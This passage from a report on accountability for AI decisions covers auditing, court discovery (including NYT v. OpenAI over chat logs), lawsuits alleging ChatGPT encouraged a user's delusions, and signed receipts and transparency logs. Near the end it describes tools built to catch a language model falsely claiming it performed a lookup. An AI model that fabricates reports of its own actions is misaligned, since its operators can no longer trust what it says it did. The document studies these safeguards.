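Incomplete collection matters less if the agency alters many records. Suppose 5% of claimants keep their signed receipts and the agency can't tell which. If it alters one entry, the chance that a receipt contradicts it is 5%. If it alters 100, the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The protection disappears if the agency can see who has downloaded a receipt, because it can then alter only the records of claimants who haven't. The agency should therefore get a vaguer warning than the Afghan managers did, one that tells it copies exist but not who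 holds them.

Deterrence, however, only works on people, such as the officials in Afghanistan and Uganda, who could read a letter and consider the risk of prison. Software that swaps two digits will keep swapping them until somebody checks, no matter who has a copy. The threat of exposure may persuade the agency's managers to test the software more carefully, but none of these experiments measured that.

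Comparing vote counts also comes closer to settling a dispute than comparing records of an AI decision. If the total photographed on the wall matches the official total, nobody changed it on the way, which is most of what the photographs were meant to show. But the system may have refused a claimant because somebody loaded the wrong income limit, even if her record matches the agency's.

### Who picks and pays AI auditors

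Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, to have independent audits every year from 2028. Gujarat's experience is a warning that requiring auditors to be independent may not make their reports reliable. Its auditors also came from separate firms. The regulator had to recertify them every two years, could strike them off for false reports, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. They still concealed most violations when the plant chose and paid them.

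Under other American schemes, developers would still typically choose and pay their own certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* examines proposals for the state to license private organisations to certify developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot with up to five of them, whose certificates would help a company in court. The article proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the danger loses its own money.

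An insurer would have a financial reason to be accurate about risks it has to pay for, but less reason to care about a wrongly refused benefit worth 1,500 pounds, particularly if few claimants sue.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Another body would audit the auditors, roughly as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

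Auditing depends on what the auditor can check as well as on payment. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | What the checker relies on |
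|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits in Gujarat | The plant | The plant | The auditor's own readings, if the auditor takes any |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The auditor's own readings, a fifth of which someone else repeats |
| Venezuelan tally sheets | Each party | Each party | Signed printouts that the party holds |
| AI audits under the American schemes | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | At today's levels of assurance, largely what the developer supplies |

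These AI audits cover a developer's safety and security practices, so they wouldn't normally reach a single refused claim at a benefits agency. But an audit of the agency would face the same difficulty over records, and an AI auditor is worse off than a pollution auditor. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same drain again ten days later, but nobody can go back to 3 March and watch the claimant type her income. Even an auditor with no ties to the agency, chosen at random and paid from a central fund, would have only the figure in the log, which is 1,420.

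Copies held by claimants could replace the repeat readings. The auditor could ask a random sample of claimants for their signed receipts and compare them with the agency's entries, without telling the agency which claimants it had asked. The auditor would not need to trust either side's unsigned account, but would still depend on the agency for the system's version and settings.

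## Discovery in court: obtaining the other side's records

An auditor has to rely on the agency for its system's version and settings, but a claimant who sues may be able to get them by court order. Discovery is the court procedure by which one party to a lawsuit obtains records from the other. A claimant holds a counterpart copy from the time the AI system decides, but she gets a copy through discovery months or years later, once there is a dispute and a judge who can enforce her request. Until then, only the agency has the record.

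### From a lawsuit to a copy

If the agency in the benefit example were American and the claimant sued it in federal court, it would have to preserve relevant records from the time it could reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be before she files one. It would also have to suspend any automatic deletion that might destroy them.

Her lawyer would then send written requests, perhaps for the decision record, the income limits loaded in March, and every refusal that month of someone who reported between 1,200 and 1,300. The agency normally has 30 days to answer. It can object that a request is irrelevant, that it covers private communications with its lawyers, or that the work would be out of proportion to what is at stake. It has to tell her if it withholds anything because of an objection. She can then ask the judge to overrule the objection.

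The judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see sensitive records and what those people may do with them. Some orders let the claimant's lawyers and experts read a file but bar the claimant from reading it. The agency then hands over the files, a step lawyers call production.

Her lawyer can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in a deposition. If the witness is an organisation, it has to choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person on the topics the other side lists. A deposition can bring out facts that no log contains. If a caseworker changed the claimant's figure after a phone call that nobody recorded, the lawyer can ask the caseworker about the call.

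Discovery can reach much more than a claimant's own copy, including other people's refusals and emails in which staff discussed a fault. But the agency's staff and lawyers search its files and initially decide what is relevant.

### When a record has gone missing

Federal Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a party should have preserved but lost. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the other side tell the jury about the loss.

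The judge may impose harsher penalties only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost record was unfavourable to that party (an "adverse inference"), tell a jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

| What happened to the agency's log | What the court can do under Rule 37(e) |
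|---|---|
| Routine deletion removed it before anyone could have expected a lawsuit | Nothing |
| The agency lost it after the claimant threatened to sue, but she has a full copy | Nothing, because her copy replaces it |
| The agency carelessly let it expire after she threatened to sue, and her case suffers | Order measures that make up for the harm |
| The agency deleted it so that she couldn't use it | Presume that it was unfavourable, or decide the case against the agency |

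Some courts used to allow an adverse inference when a party had lost a record merely through carelessness. The committee that rewrote the rule in 2015 rejected this, because the lost record might have helped either side. For the same reason, the ombudsman in the earlier example could infer little from a missing log.

But intent is hard to prove, because logs also lose entries by accident. Suppose an operator would have to pay 600,000 dollars if it handed over an intact log, and the same amount if a court found that it had deleted the log deliberately. If the other side could prove intent in three cases out of ten, an operator that deleted its log would expect to pay 180,000 dollars. Fines and the risk of prosecution would raise that figure, but they also require proof of what the operator did. If a union held a full copy, the operator would gain nothing by deleting its own.

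### Europe's presumption of a defect

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the 1985 rules still apply to claims about older products.

Under Article 9, an injured person who shows that her claim is plausible can ask a court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The defendant can ask for the claimant's evidence in the same way. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present complicated evidence in a form the other side can understand. According to the directive's preamble, the duty to disclose includes creating new documents by compiling or sorting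 evidence that the defendant already has.

Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product was defective. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything, which makes this presumption much easier to obtain than the American one. The defendant can try to rebut it. The claimant must still prove that she suffered damage and the defect caused it, although Article 10 contains further presumptions for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

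A company that deleted its logs a year ago no longer has them "at its disposal", so the presumption for withholding evidence may not apply. Another part of Article 10 partly fills this gap by presuming a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks logging required by law. For high-risk AI systems, though, the AI Act's logging requirement doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

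The directive would not help the benefit claimant even if she lived in the EU. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly refused payment. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems in a wider range of claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

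### Twenty million chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers later joined it in a Manhattan federal court. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them to users.

The Times had copies of some outputs because it had prompted the models itself, and it attached examples to its complaint. OpenAI responds in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times manipulated its prompts to force the models to repeat articles. The copies are evidence that a model could reproduce an article, but only OpenAI's logs could show how often it did so for ordinary users.

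The Times wrote to OpenAI in January 2024 asking it to preserve users' requests and the models' outputs. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' later request for penalties, OpenAI kept deleting chats and, at least 24 times, compressed logs in a way that made them unsearchable. A year after the letter, OpenAI told the court that it could not preserve only the chats that mentioned the publishers' content.

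On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if users had asked OpenAI to delete it. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. Wang ended this requirement that October, but the logs already saved stayed accessible, and OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged (Willison, 2025).

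The two sides also argued about how many chats OpenAI should hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million from a two-year period. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the publishers accepted. When OpenAI had finished, or nearly finished, removing the details, it proposed to search the sample for keywords instead of producing all of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) dates her order to 7 November and her refusal to reconsider it to early December.

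OpenAI had argued that 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant. Even if that were true, the remaining 0.01% would be 2,000 chats, and nobody can work out how common something is without also counting the cases where it didn't happen. OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in a memorandum that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate (OpenAI, 2025). He upheld the order on 5 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case* (Berg, 2026).

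By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, on 15 December, but an AI tool had blacked out more than 19 billion items in it. Wang said this was over a thousand per chat and called the data unusable. A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers had first asked for output logs in May and June 2024, so they waited more than a year and a half for usable logs.

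In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that she put off deciding whether to impose penalties. The publishers had already asked her to hold OpenAI in contempt over the deleted and compressed logs, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*.

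### A second deposition

In a sworn statement in May 2025, Vincent Monaco of OpenAI told the court that the company had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular content and would have to build one. The publishers questioned him in January 2026 as OpenAI's chosen witness. Wang found that he had been badly prepared and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed the questioning, so she ordered him to testify again.

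The publishers say that at the second deposition, in April, Monaco admitted that OpenAI could search its logs and had done so. They also say that by June 2023, months before the Times sued, OpenAI had assembled 78 million chats with identifying details removed. On 9 July 2026 they asked the court to penalise OpenAI. The public version of their motion blacks out most of Monaco's testimony, so outsiders can't check the accusation against it.

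The publishers also allege that OpenAI in effect tampered with the sample of 20 million chats, even if it didn't intend to. They say it replaced more than a million of the chats they had selected because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They call this 10% of the sample, but their figures add up to about 9%.

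If users delete chats for reasons unrelated to news articles, random replacements would hardly change the results. But someone who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the chat. The publishers also argue that the final sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" use of their articles, and to tell the jury so. They also want their legal costs. Part of the request relies on Rule 37(e), including the section that requires intent. Another part relies on Rule 37(b), which lets a judge penalise a party for disobeying a court order and doesn't require a finding of intent. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own lawsuit, says the publishers seek no penalties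 against Microsoft, the other main defendant.

OpenAI answered the sanctions motion in August, calling it an "end run around proving their case" and describing the "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" it had spent on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued the publishers were complaining about routine practices and mischaracterising events.

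The two sides even disagree about whether the publishers already had the 78 million chats. In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that the data had been available since April 2025 on a machine they could inspect. The publishers reply that OpenAI had spent months refusing, on privacy grounds, to produce the same data. If OpenAI is right, the publishers had access for a year to evidence they were demanding and didn't recognise it.

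OpenAI, in turn, accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how extensively its staff used OpenAI's models. It also says the publishers' lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded a study they cited. The court granted OpenAI's motion about the study in October 2026, and the publishers withdrew the study. As an opponent, OpenAI had a reason to look into who paid for the study, which a neutral archive might not have done.

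*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court had not decided the main copyright question by 2 November 2026. OpenAI's own list of events in the case runs to the end of October and includes no ruling on the July motion, so the allegations about hidden search tools remain unproven. Wang's findings about the first deposition and the unusable redactions are firmer, and they show how much a party can delay its opponent even when a judge is watching closely.

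### Two chat histories

Two lawsuits over deaths show what difference it makes whether the people suing already have the records.

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and printed more than 3,000 pages of them. When they sued OpenAI that August, they could quote the chats in their complaint without first asking OpenAI for records.

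OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint "included selective portions of his chats that require more context". It filed the transcripts with the court under seal, so the public couldn't read them. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The public dispute was therefore about which passages matter and what they mean. The family had a reason to quote the chats that looked worst for OpenAI, and OpenAI had a reason to produce the rest, as we would expect from the argument for giving copies to opponents. A court with the full transcripts can judge whether either side has quoted them unfairly, but the transcripts alone may not be enough for it to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

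Suzanne Adams's estate started with far fewer records. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions, including the belief that she was part of a conspiracy against him. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI refuses to release full ChatGPT chat history after user commits suicide*, which summarises a report by the news site Ars Technica, the family had only the chats Soelberg had shown in videos he posted online, and none from the days and hours before the deaths. They said OpenAI would not give them the full history. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it was studying the filing.

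In Adams's case, the videos were copies made without a lawsuit in mind, and they contained only what Soelberg wanted to show. The missing chats might help the estate, or they might show ChatGPT urging Soelberg to get help. Before suing, the estate depended on OpenAI's cooperation to get them. Once it had sued, it could request them through discovery, and OpenAI had a duty to preserve them.

Giving each user a copy would not have solved this problem, because the copy would have gone to Soelberg, and his mother was not a party to the conversations. Her estate would have needed access to his files or an order against OpenAI. The Raines could read their son's chats because they could get into his account, but other families may not have that access.

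### What the car had kept

A party that denies having a record is hard to contradict without evidence from another source, which in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) was the car.

In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Within minutes the car had sent crash data, including video, to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the victims' lawyers asked for these data, Tesla said it couldn't find them.

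The car's Autopilot computer had survived, and the lawyers had experts examine its memory chip. Deleting a file often leaves its contents in place until something overwrites them. The experts recovered data, along with signs that the car had uploaded the package and that Tesla's servers had confirmed receiving it. Tesla then found the package on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had been clumsy but had not tried to hide anything.

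In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The verdict can't be attributed to the recovered data alone, because the jury also heard evidence about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot and where it let drivers use it.

The data survived by luck. If a scrapyard had crushed the computer, or new data had overwritten the old file, the lawyers would have had little evidence to challenge Tesla's answer. A benefit claimant lacks even this chance, because the agency's system runs on the agency's machines and leaves her nothing to examine. Sub-postmasters were in the same position with Horizon.

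### Counting 168 cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines whether people who obtain evidence about an algorithm do better when they challenge its decisions. The survey covers 168 legal and regulatory cases from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, on subjects such as hiring, housing, credit and government benefits. Challengers had "full" access if they got the inputs and outputs, plus either the system's logic or comparable cases, and "partial" access if they got outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. A success is a judgment, court order or regulator's finding in the challenger's favour, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

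| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Only one challenge succeeded without access to the other side's records. California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts in 2021 after a public outcry. In four other cases, the challengers got a detailed explanation of the decision but no evidence to check it against, and all four challenges failed.

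The gap between 93% and 9% is large, but Stewart doesn't claim that access caused it. Lawyers decline cases they can't prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the survey. Judges may be more willing to order discovery for claims that already look strong, and defendants often settle once damaging records come out.

This kind of selection could make access to evidence look decisive even if it had no effect. Suppose that 100 people with strong cases and 100 with weak ones sue, and that the strong cases win 95% of the time and the weak ones 5%, with or without access. If judges grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, 86% of the people with access win, compared with 14% of those without it.

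Stewart's coding may also widen the gap. A single researcher, who could see how each case ended, decided how much access the challengers had. In borderline cases, the researcher coded challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if they could make only a general complaint. Specific claims probably win more often regardless of access. The researcher coded 50 of the cases again two weeks later and gave the same answer on access in 47, which shows consistency, but a second person might have disagreed with many of the answers.

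The six failures with full access are especially doubtful. All were lawsuits against online platforms, such as *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Force v. Facebook*. Courts dismissed all six on the basis of the complaint, which normally happens before discovery, so it is hard to see how the challengers could have examined the algorithms fully, as Stewart writes they did. Stewart also attributes the losses to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, but one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, was decided under anti-terrorism law.

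If those six cases belong in the row for no access, the comparison becomes 101 of 103 against 1 of 17. This widens the gap but also makes the coding look less reliable. Stewart's broader point, that evidence is useless if the law doesn't recognise the claim, is still correct. The survey suggests that almost nobody successfully challenges an algorithm in court without evidence about it, but it is a poor guide to how many more people would win if they had some.

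### People who never get to court

Discovery helps only those who can start a case and keep it going. The Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to its financial filings (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Someone with a £1,500 claim can't litigate on that scale.

Stewart's data show the same pattern. Government agencies and well-funded public-interest groups had access to evidence in all 85 of their finished cases. People with private lawyers had it in 17 of 25, excluding the platform cases. Many American employers and consumer companies also require disputes to go to private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower and the results are often confidential.

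Some systems provide records without an expensive fight over disclosure. When someone appeals a British benefits decision to a tribunal, the Department for Work and Pensions normally has to send the tribunal and the claimant all the relevant documents it holds. The claimant pays no fee and doesn't need a lawyer, but she gets only what the department has kept.

No penalty can produce a record that never existed. Suppose the agency's web form had swapped the digits before saving them. A court could order the agency to produce the form's old code, which might reveal the fault, but the claimant's lawyer would need a reason to ask for it. A signed receipt for 1,240, if the claimant had one, would give her lawyer that reason.

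## Signed receipts and shared logs: how each party can hold proof

A claimant who relies on discovery gets her evidence late, and only if the agency kept it. Signed receipts would give her evidence on the day she applied, and also give the agency evidence against her. Cryptographers call this goal non-repudiation, meaning neither side can later deny having sent or received a message.

### Five steps for one claim

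Each side needs its own signing key, which it must keep secret. The agency publishes the matching public key, and the claimant registers hers when she proves her identity. If the agency stored the claimant's signing key on its server, it could sign "income 1,420" in her name. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, apply the same rule to researchers, because a researcher who held the key could sign a record of an experiment that never took place.

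| Step | What the claimant can then prove | What the agency can then prove | What they can still deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Her phone signs "claim 7731, income 1,240" and sends it | Nothing, since she could have signed it at any time | She reported 1,240 | The agency can deny receiving it |
| 2. The agency adds the time, signs the whole file and returns it | The agency received 1,240 at 10:02 on 3 March | As before | The agency can deny having decided |
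| 3. The system decides | As before | As before | The agency can deny having run the system, or having run it twice |
| 4. The agency signs the hash of her input, the output, the version, the settings and the time together, and sends the file | The agency refused a claim reporting 1,240, and which version it said it used | As before | The claimant can deny receiving the refusal |
| 5. Her phone signs the hash of that file and returns it | As before | She received the refusal on 3 March | Neither can deny a message, though either may have signed something false |

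A signature is useful mainly as evidence against the person who made it, so the agency's signatures in steps 2 and 4 protect the claimant, and the claimant's signatures in steps 1 and 5 protect the agency. A claimant without a key could skip her own signatures and still hold all the proof she needs.

Step 2 also reveals some errors immediately. If the agency's software swapped the digits on arrival, the receipt would show 1,420 and her phone would reject it that morning instead of five months later. The agency shouldn't write the phone's software, though, because a faulty form could swap the digits before she signed.

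If the system's output is partly random, the agency could run it five times during step 3 and keep only the one run that ended in a refusal. Scientists can cheat in the same way by reporting only their best run. Keita and Homan propose that an outside service register every run as it ends, including failed ones, but this misses any run the service can't observe.

In step 4, one signature has to cover the whole file. If the agency signed "refused" and "version 4.2" separately, it could later pair the refusal with a different version. The combined file also makes it harder for the agency to hide that its system used 1,420 instead of 1,240. Including the hash of 1,420 would contradict the agency's own receipt from step 2, while including the hash of 1,240 would mean signing a refusal that a limit of 1,300 doesn't explain. The agency can still lie about the version or settings, which the claimant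 never saw.

Without step 5, the agency has only its own note that it sent the refusal. For this reason, *AIREP* treats sending and receiving as separate facts and doesn't count a sender's report as evidence of delivery.

### Whoever signs last can stop

Either side can break off the protocol when it suits them. After step 1, the agency has a signed claim and can withhold the receipt. After step 4, the claimant has read the refusal and can decline to acknowledge it, then appeal late and say the refusal never came. Reversing the order doesn't help, because she would then have to acknowledge a decision before receiving it.

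Cryptographers call this the fair-exchange problem. *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024) lists what a solution should achieve: both sides get what they wanted or neither does, the exchange finishes if both follow the protocol and the network works, and either side can end it without waiting forever.

*Automatic Methods for Analyzing Non-Repudiation Protocols with an Active Intruder* (2007) cites earlier proofs that two parties can't guarantee a fair exchange on their own. To see roughly why, suppose a fair exchange existed with a fixed number of messages. Whoever sends the last message has already received everything they will get, so they could stop before sending it. For the exchange to be fair even then, the other side must already have everything too, so the last message is unnecessary. The same reasoning eliminates the message before it, and so on until no messages are left and nobody has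 received anything.

The parties can come close to exchanging signatures simultaneously by revealing them a few digits at a time, so that neither is ever far ahead. But an agency with faster computers could stop early and guess the rest of the other party's signature.

A trusted third party solves the problem. In the simplest arrangement, both sides send it everything, and it passes each half to the other side once it has both. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) calls this foolproof but extremely costly, because the third party has to handle every exchange.

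An "optimistic" protocol needs the third party only when something goes wrong. *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments* (2016) credits the idea to Asokan and colleagues and describes how it works. For the benefit decision, it would go like this:

1. The agency sends the signed decision in a locked form. The claimant's phone can check that it contains a properly signed decision on her claim, but only the third party could unlock it.
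2. She sends her acknowledgement, locked in the same way.
3. The agency sends the readable decision.
4. She sends the readable acknowledgement.

If the agency stops responding after receiving her locked acknowledgement, she sends the third party the locked decision and her readable acknowledgement. The third party unlocks the decision for her and keeps the acknowledgement for the agency. If she stops responding after reading the decision, the agency can ask the third party to unlock her acknowledgement. If she never answers the first message, the agency can ask the third party to cancel the exchange, and neither side gets anything. The third party has to record which request came first, or the agency could cancel an exchange and then complete it.

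If one exchange in a hundred goes wrong, the third party handles 100 of the agency's 10,000 claims, whereas a neutral archive would handle all of them. But a claimant who never answers could block a refusal indefinitely, so the agency would also need a legal rule that treats a decision as delivered after a set time, as many legal systems do with posted letters.

### Two versions of one log

The claimant's receipts protect her own entry, but they don't show whether the agency gives everyone the same account of its other decisions. The agency might show an auditor a log with 180 refusals in March and show a claimants' union a log with 312. Both logs could be valid Merkle trees, and every proof of inclusion would verify against the root its reader had received.

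To prevent such a split view, the agency can keep a public log that it can only add to, and sign a summary of each version stating the number of entries and the root hash. Readers can then compare summaries, and if two signed summaries give different hashes for the same number of entries, they prove that the agency kept two logs without anyone having to decide which reader to believe.

The largest system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects web browsing. A browser relies on certificate authorities, organisations that sign certificates stating which cryptographic key belongs to which website. A false certificate can let a criminal or a government impersonate a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, the authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to adding the certificate, typically within 24 hours. Anyone can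 then search the logs for certificates that misuse their site's name. Rogue certificates from Symantec came to light this way, according to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026).

Chrome, Firefox and Safari require each certificate to have receipts from two logs, or three if it lasts more than 180 days. But a log could sign a receipt and never add the certificate. A browser could catch this by asking the log to prove that it contains the certificate. None of the browsers Treitz examined does this, partly because the request would reveal to the log which site the user was visiting.

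Treitz used automated proof software to work out what the system guarantees. If the logs are honest, an auditor who knows which certificates are genuine can always identify an authority that issues a false one. If a log helps the authority, a false certificate can go unnoticed. For users who opt in, Chrome sends a random selection of their receipts to Google, which looks for the matching log entries. Treitz finds that this check removes the need to trust the logs, but that having readers compare summaries does not, because comparison can't reveal an entry missing from every version of the log.

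Claimants' receipts would have the same limitation. They wouldn't expose a missing entry until someone, such as a union, collected them and checked them against the agency's log.

### Witnesses who sign only one history

Comparing summaries after the event leaves time for a false one to do harm. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed checking each summary before readers accept it. The log's keeper sends each new summary to a group of independent witnesses. Each witness checks that the summary extends the last one they signed, with nothing removed or rewritten, then signs it. Readers reject any summary with too few signatures. In tests, 8,000 witnesses signed together in about two seconds, and their combined signature was roughly 100 bytes.

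Like any outside checkpoint, these signatures don't show that an entry is true, only that everyone sees the same one.

Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* shows how little effort this now takes. The keyserver, which looks up people's encryption keys by email address, uses three witnesses from a free public network and requires signatures from two of them, which adds less than a second. A witness needs to store only the latest summary, so running one takes few resources.

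Under a 2-of-3 rule, a log can deceive readers with the help of one dishonest witness, although Valsorda writes that readers are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log. The log could show one history to witness A and another to witness C, while witness B signs both. Each history would then have two signatures, and neither A nor C would have seen anything wrong. In general, if readers require q signatures from N witnesses, any two groups of q witnesses share at least 2q − N members, and only those shared members have to cheat.

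| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

One of the keyserver's three witnesses belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the keyserver, so Geomys could produce a split view without anyone's help. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this, but the log would then stop whenever any witness was offline. For the benefits agency's log, the claimants' union would make a good witness because it has no reason to help the agency keep two histories.

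Witnessing is still at an early stage. Google runs test and staging witnesses and is preparing one for production. *Fortress* (2026) explores whether users could detect split views through people they already know, such as their contacts in a messaging app, without a shared public bulletin board.

Finding organisations to run the logs has been harder than the cryptography. Writing for the Chrome team, DeBlasio (2026) says in *Welcome to mtcs@* that capacity for Certificate Transparency logs has been a challenge for years because there are few incentives to run one. For its next generation of certificates, Chrome plans to require signatures from both the issuing authority and a mirror, a full copy of the authority's log kept by a different organisation. Chrome expects the authorities to run mirrors for one another, at least at first. Since many of them compete for customers, this would be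 close to having rivals hold each other's records.

### Receipts from the services an AI agent calls

Suppose the claimant has an AI agent fill in the form for her. The company hosting the agent normally keeps the only record of what the agent sent, so she has to trust that company as well as the agency. Under Sello, the protocol in *Notarized Agents*, the service that receives the agent's call writes the record instead.

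The agent's owner first gives it an authorisation token, a signed file showing services that it may act for her. The token contains her public encryption key, and the token issuer's signature prevents the agent or its host from substituting another key. When the agent calls a service, the service carries out or refuses the request, then writes a receipt. The receipt records the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and posts it to a public log that independent witnesses check. She later searches the log for her token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

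In the benefit case, the service is the agency, so its receipt serves the same purpose as step 2 of the two-party protocol. The hosting company can't forge or read the receipt.

The security analysis assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the host's computers and the network between them, and who can read the whole log and add anything to it. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

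The cryptography takes little computing time or storage. On a laptop, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt took up 467 bytes, however large the action was, and checking 100,000 of them would take about 32 seconds. The tests used a stand-in log on the same laptop, so the figures leave out network delays.

*Notarized Agents* is frank about the gaps:

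- An agent that calls no service leaves no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish an idle agent from one that acted by some unrecorded route.
- A service that colludes with the host can sign a false receipt. If the action should have involved other services too, the lack of receipts from them looks suspicious but proves nothing.
- A log that holds twenty of the owner's receipts could return ten, and all ten would check out. She could download the whole log, or have services post to several logs and search them all.
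- An owner who loses her decryption key can never read her past receipts.

The largest gap is that no service has adopted Sello, and none has much reason to, because a receipt creates evidence against the service that signs it. *Notarized Agents* suggests that regulators could require receipts, that payment systems could pay only the services that issue them, or that customers could pay more for services that do. Only a legal requirement would be likely to get a benefits agency to issue receipts, since it has no competitors and isn't paid by claimants.

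A service might have a better reason to sign receipts if it got something in return. For example, if an AI agent orders forty chairs and its owner later denies it, the shop will want the owner's signature on the order. The shop might be willing to give a signed receipt in exchange.

### One signature or two

In most designs for signed AI records, the operator signs. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that runs an AI agent's tools and signs a receipt for each use. The language model never has the signing key, so if it claims to have looked up a claimant's pay and no receipt exists, the software can detect the fabrication. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses similar receipts and prevents the model from getting its own prose signed. Both designs protect the operator from its model, but other parties still have to trust the operator.

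The receipts in *Tool Receipts* have another weakness as evidence. The software makes and checks them with the same secret key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. If the agency gave the claimant that key, a tribunal couldn't tell which of them had made a receipt.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system in which the operator returns a numbered, signed receipt with each decision. A client who keeps the receipt can later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. The operator can still keep different histories for different clients unless the clients compare theirs or an outside witness also signs.

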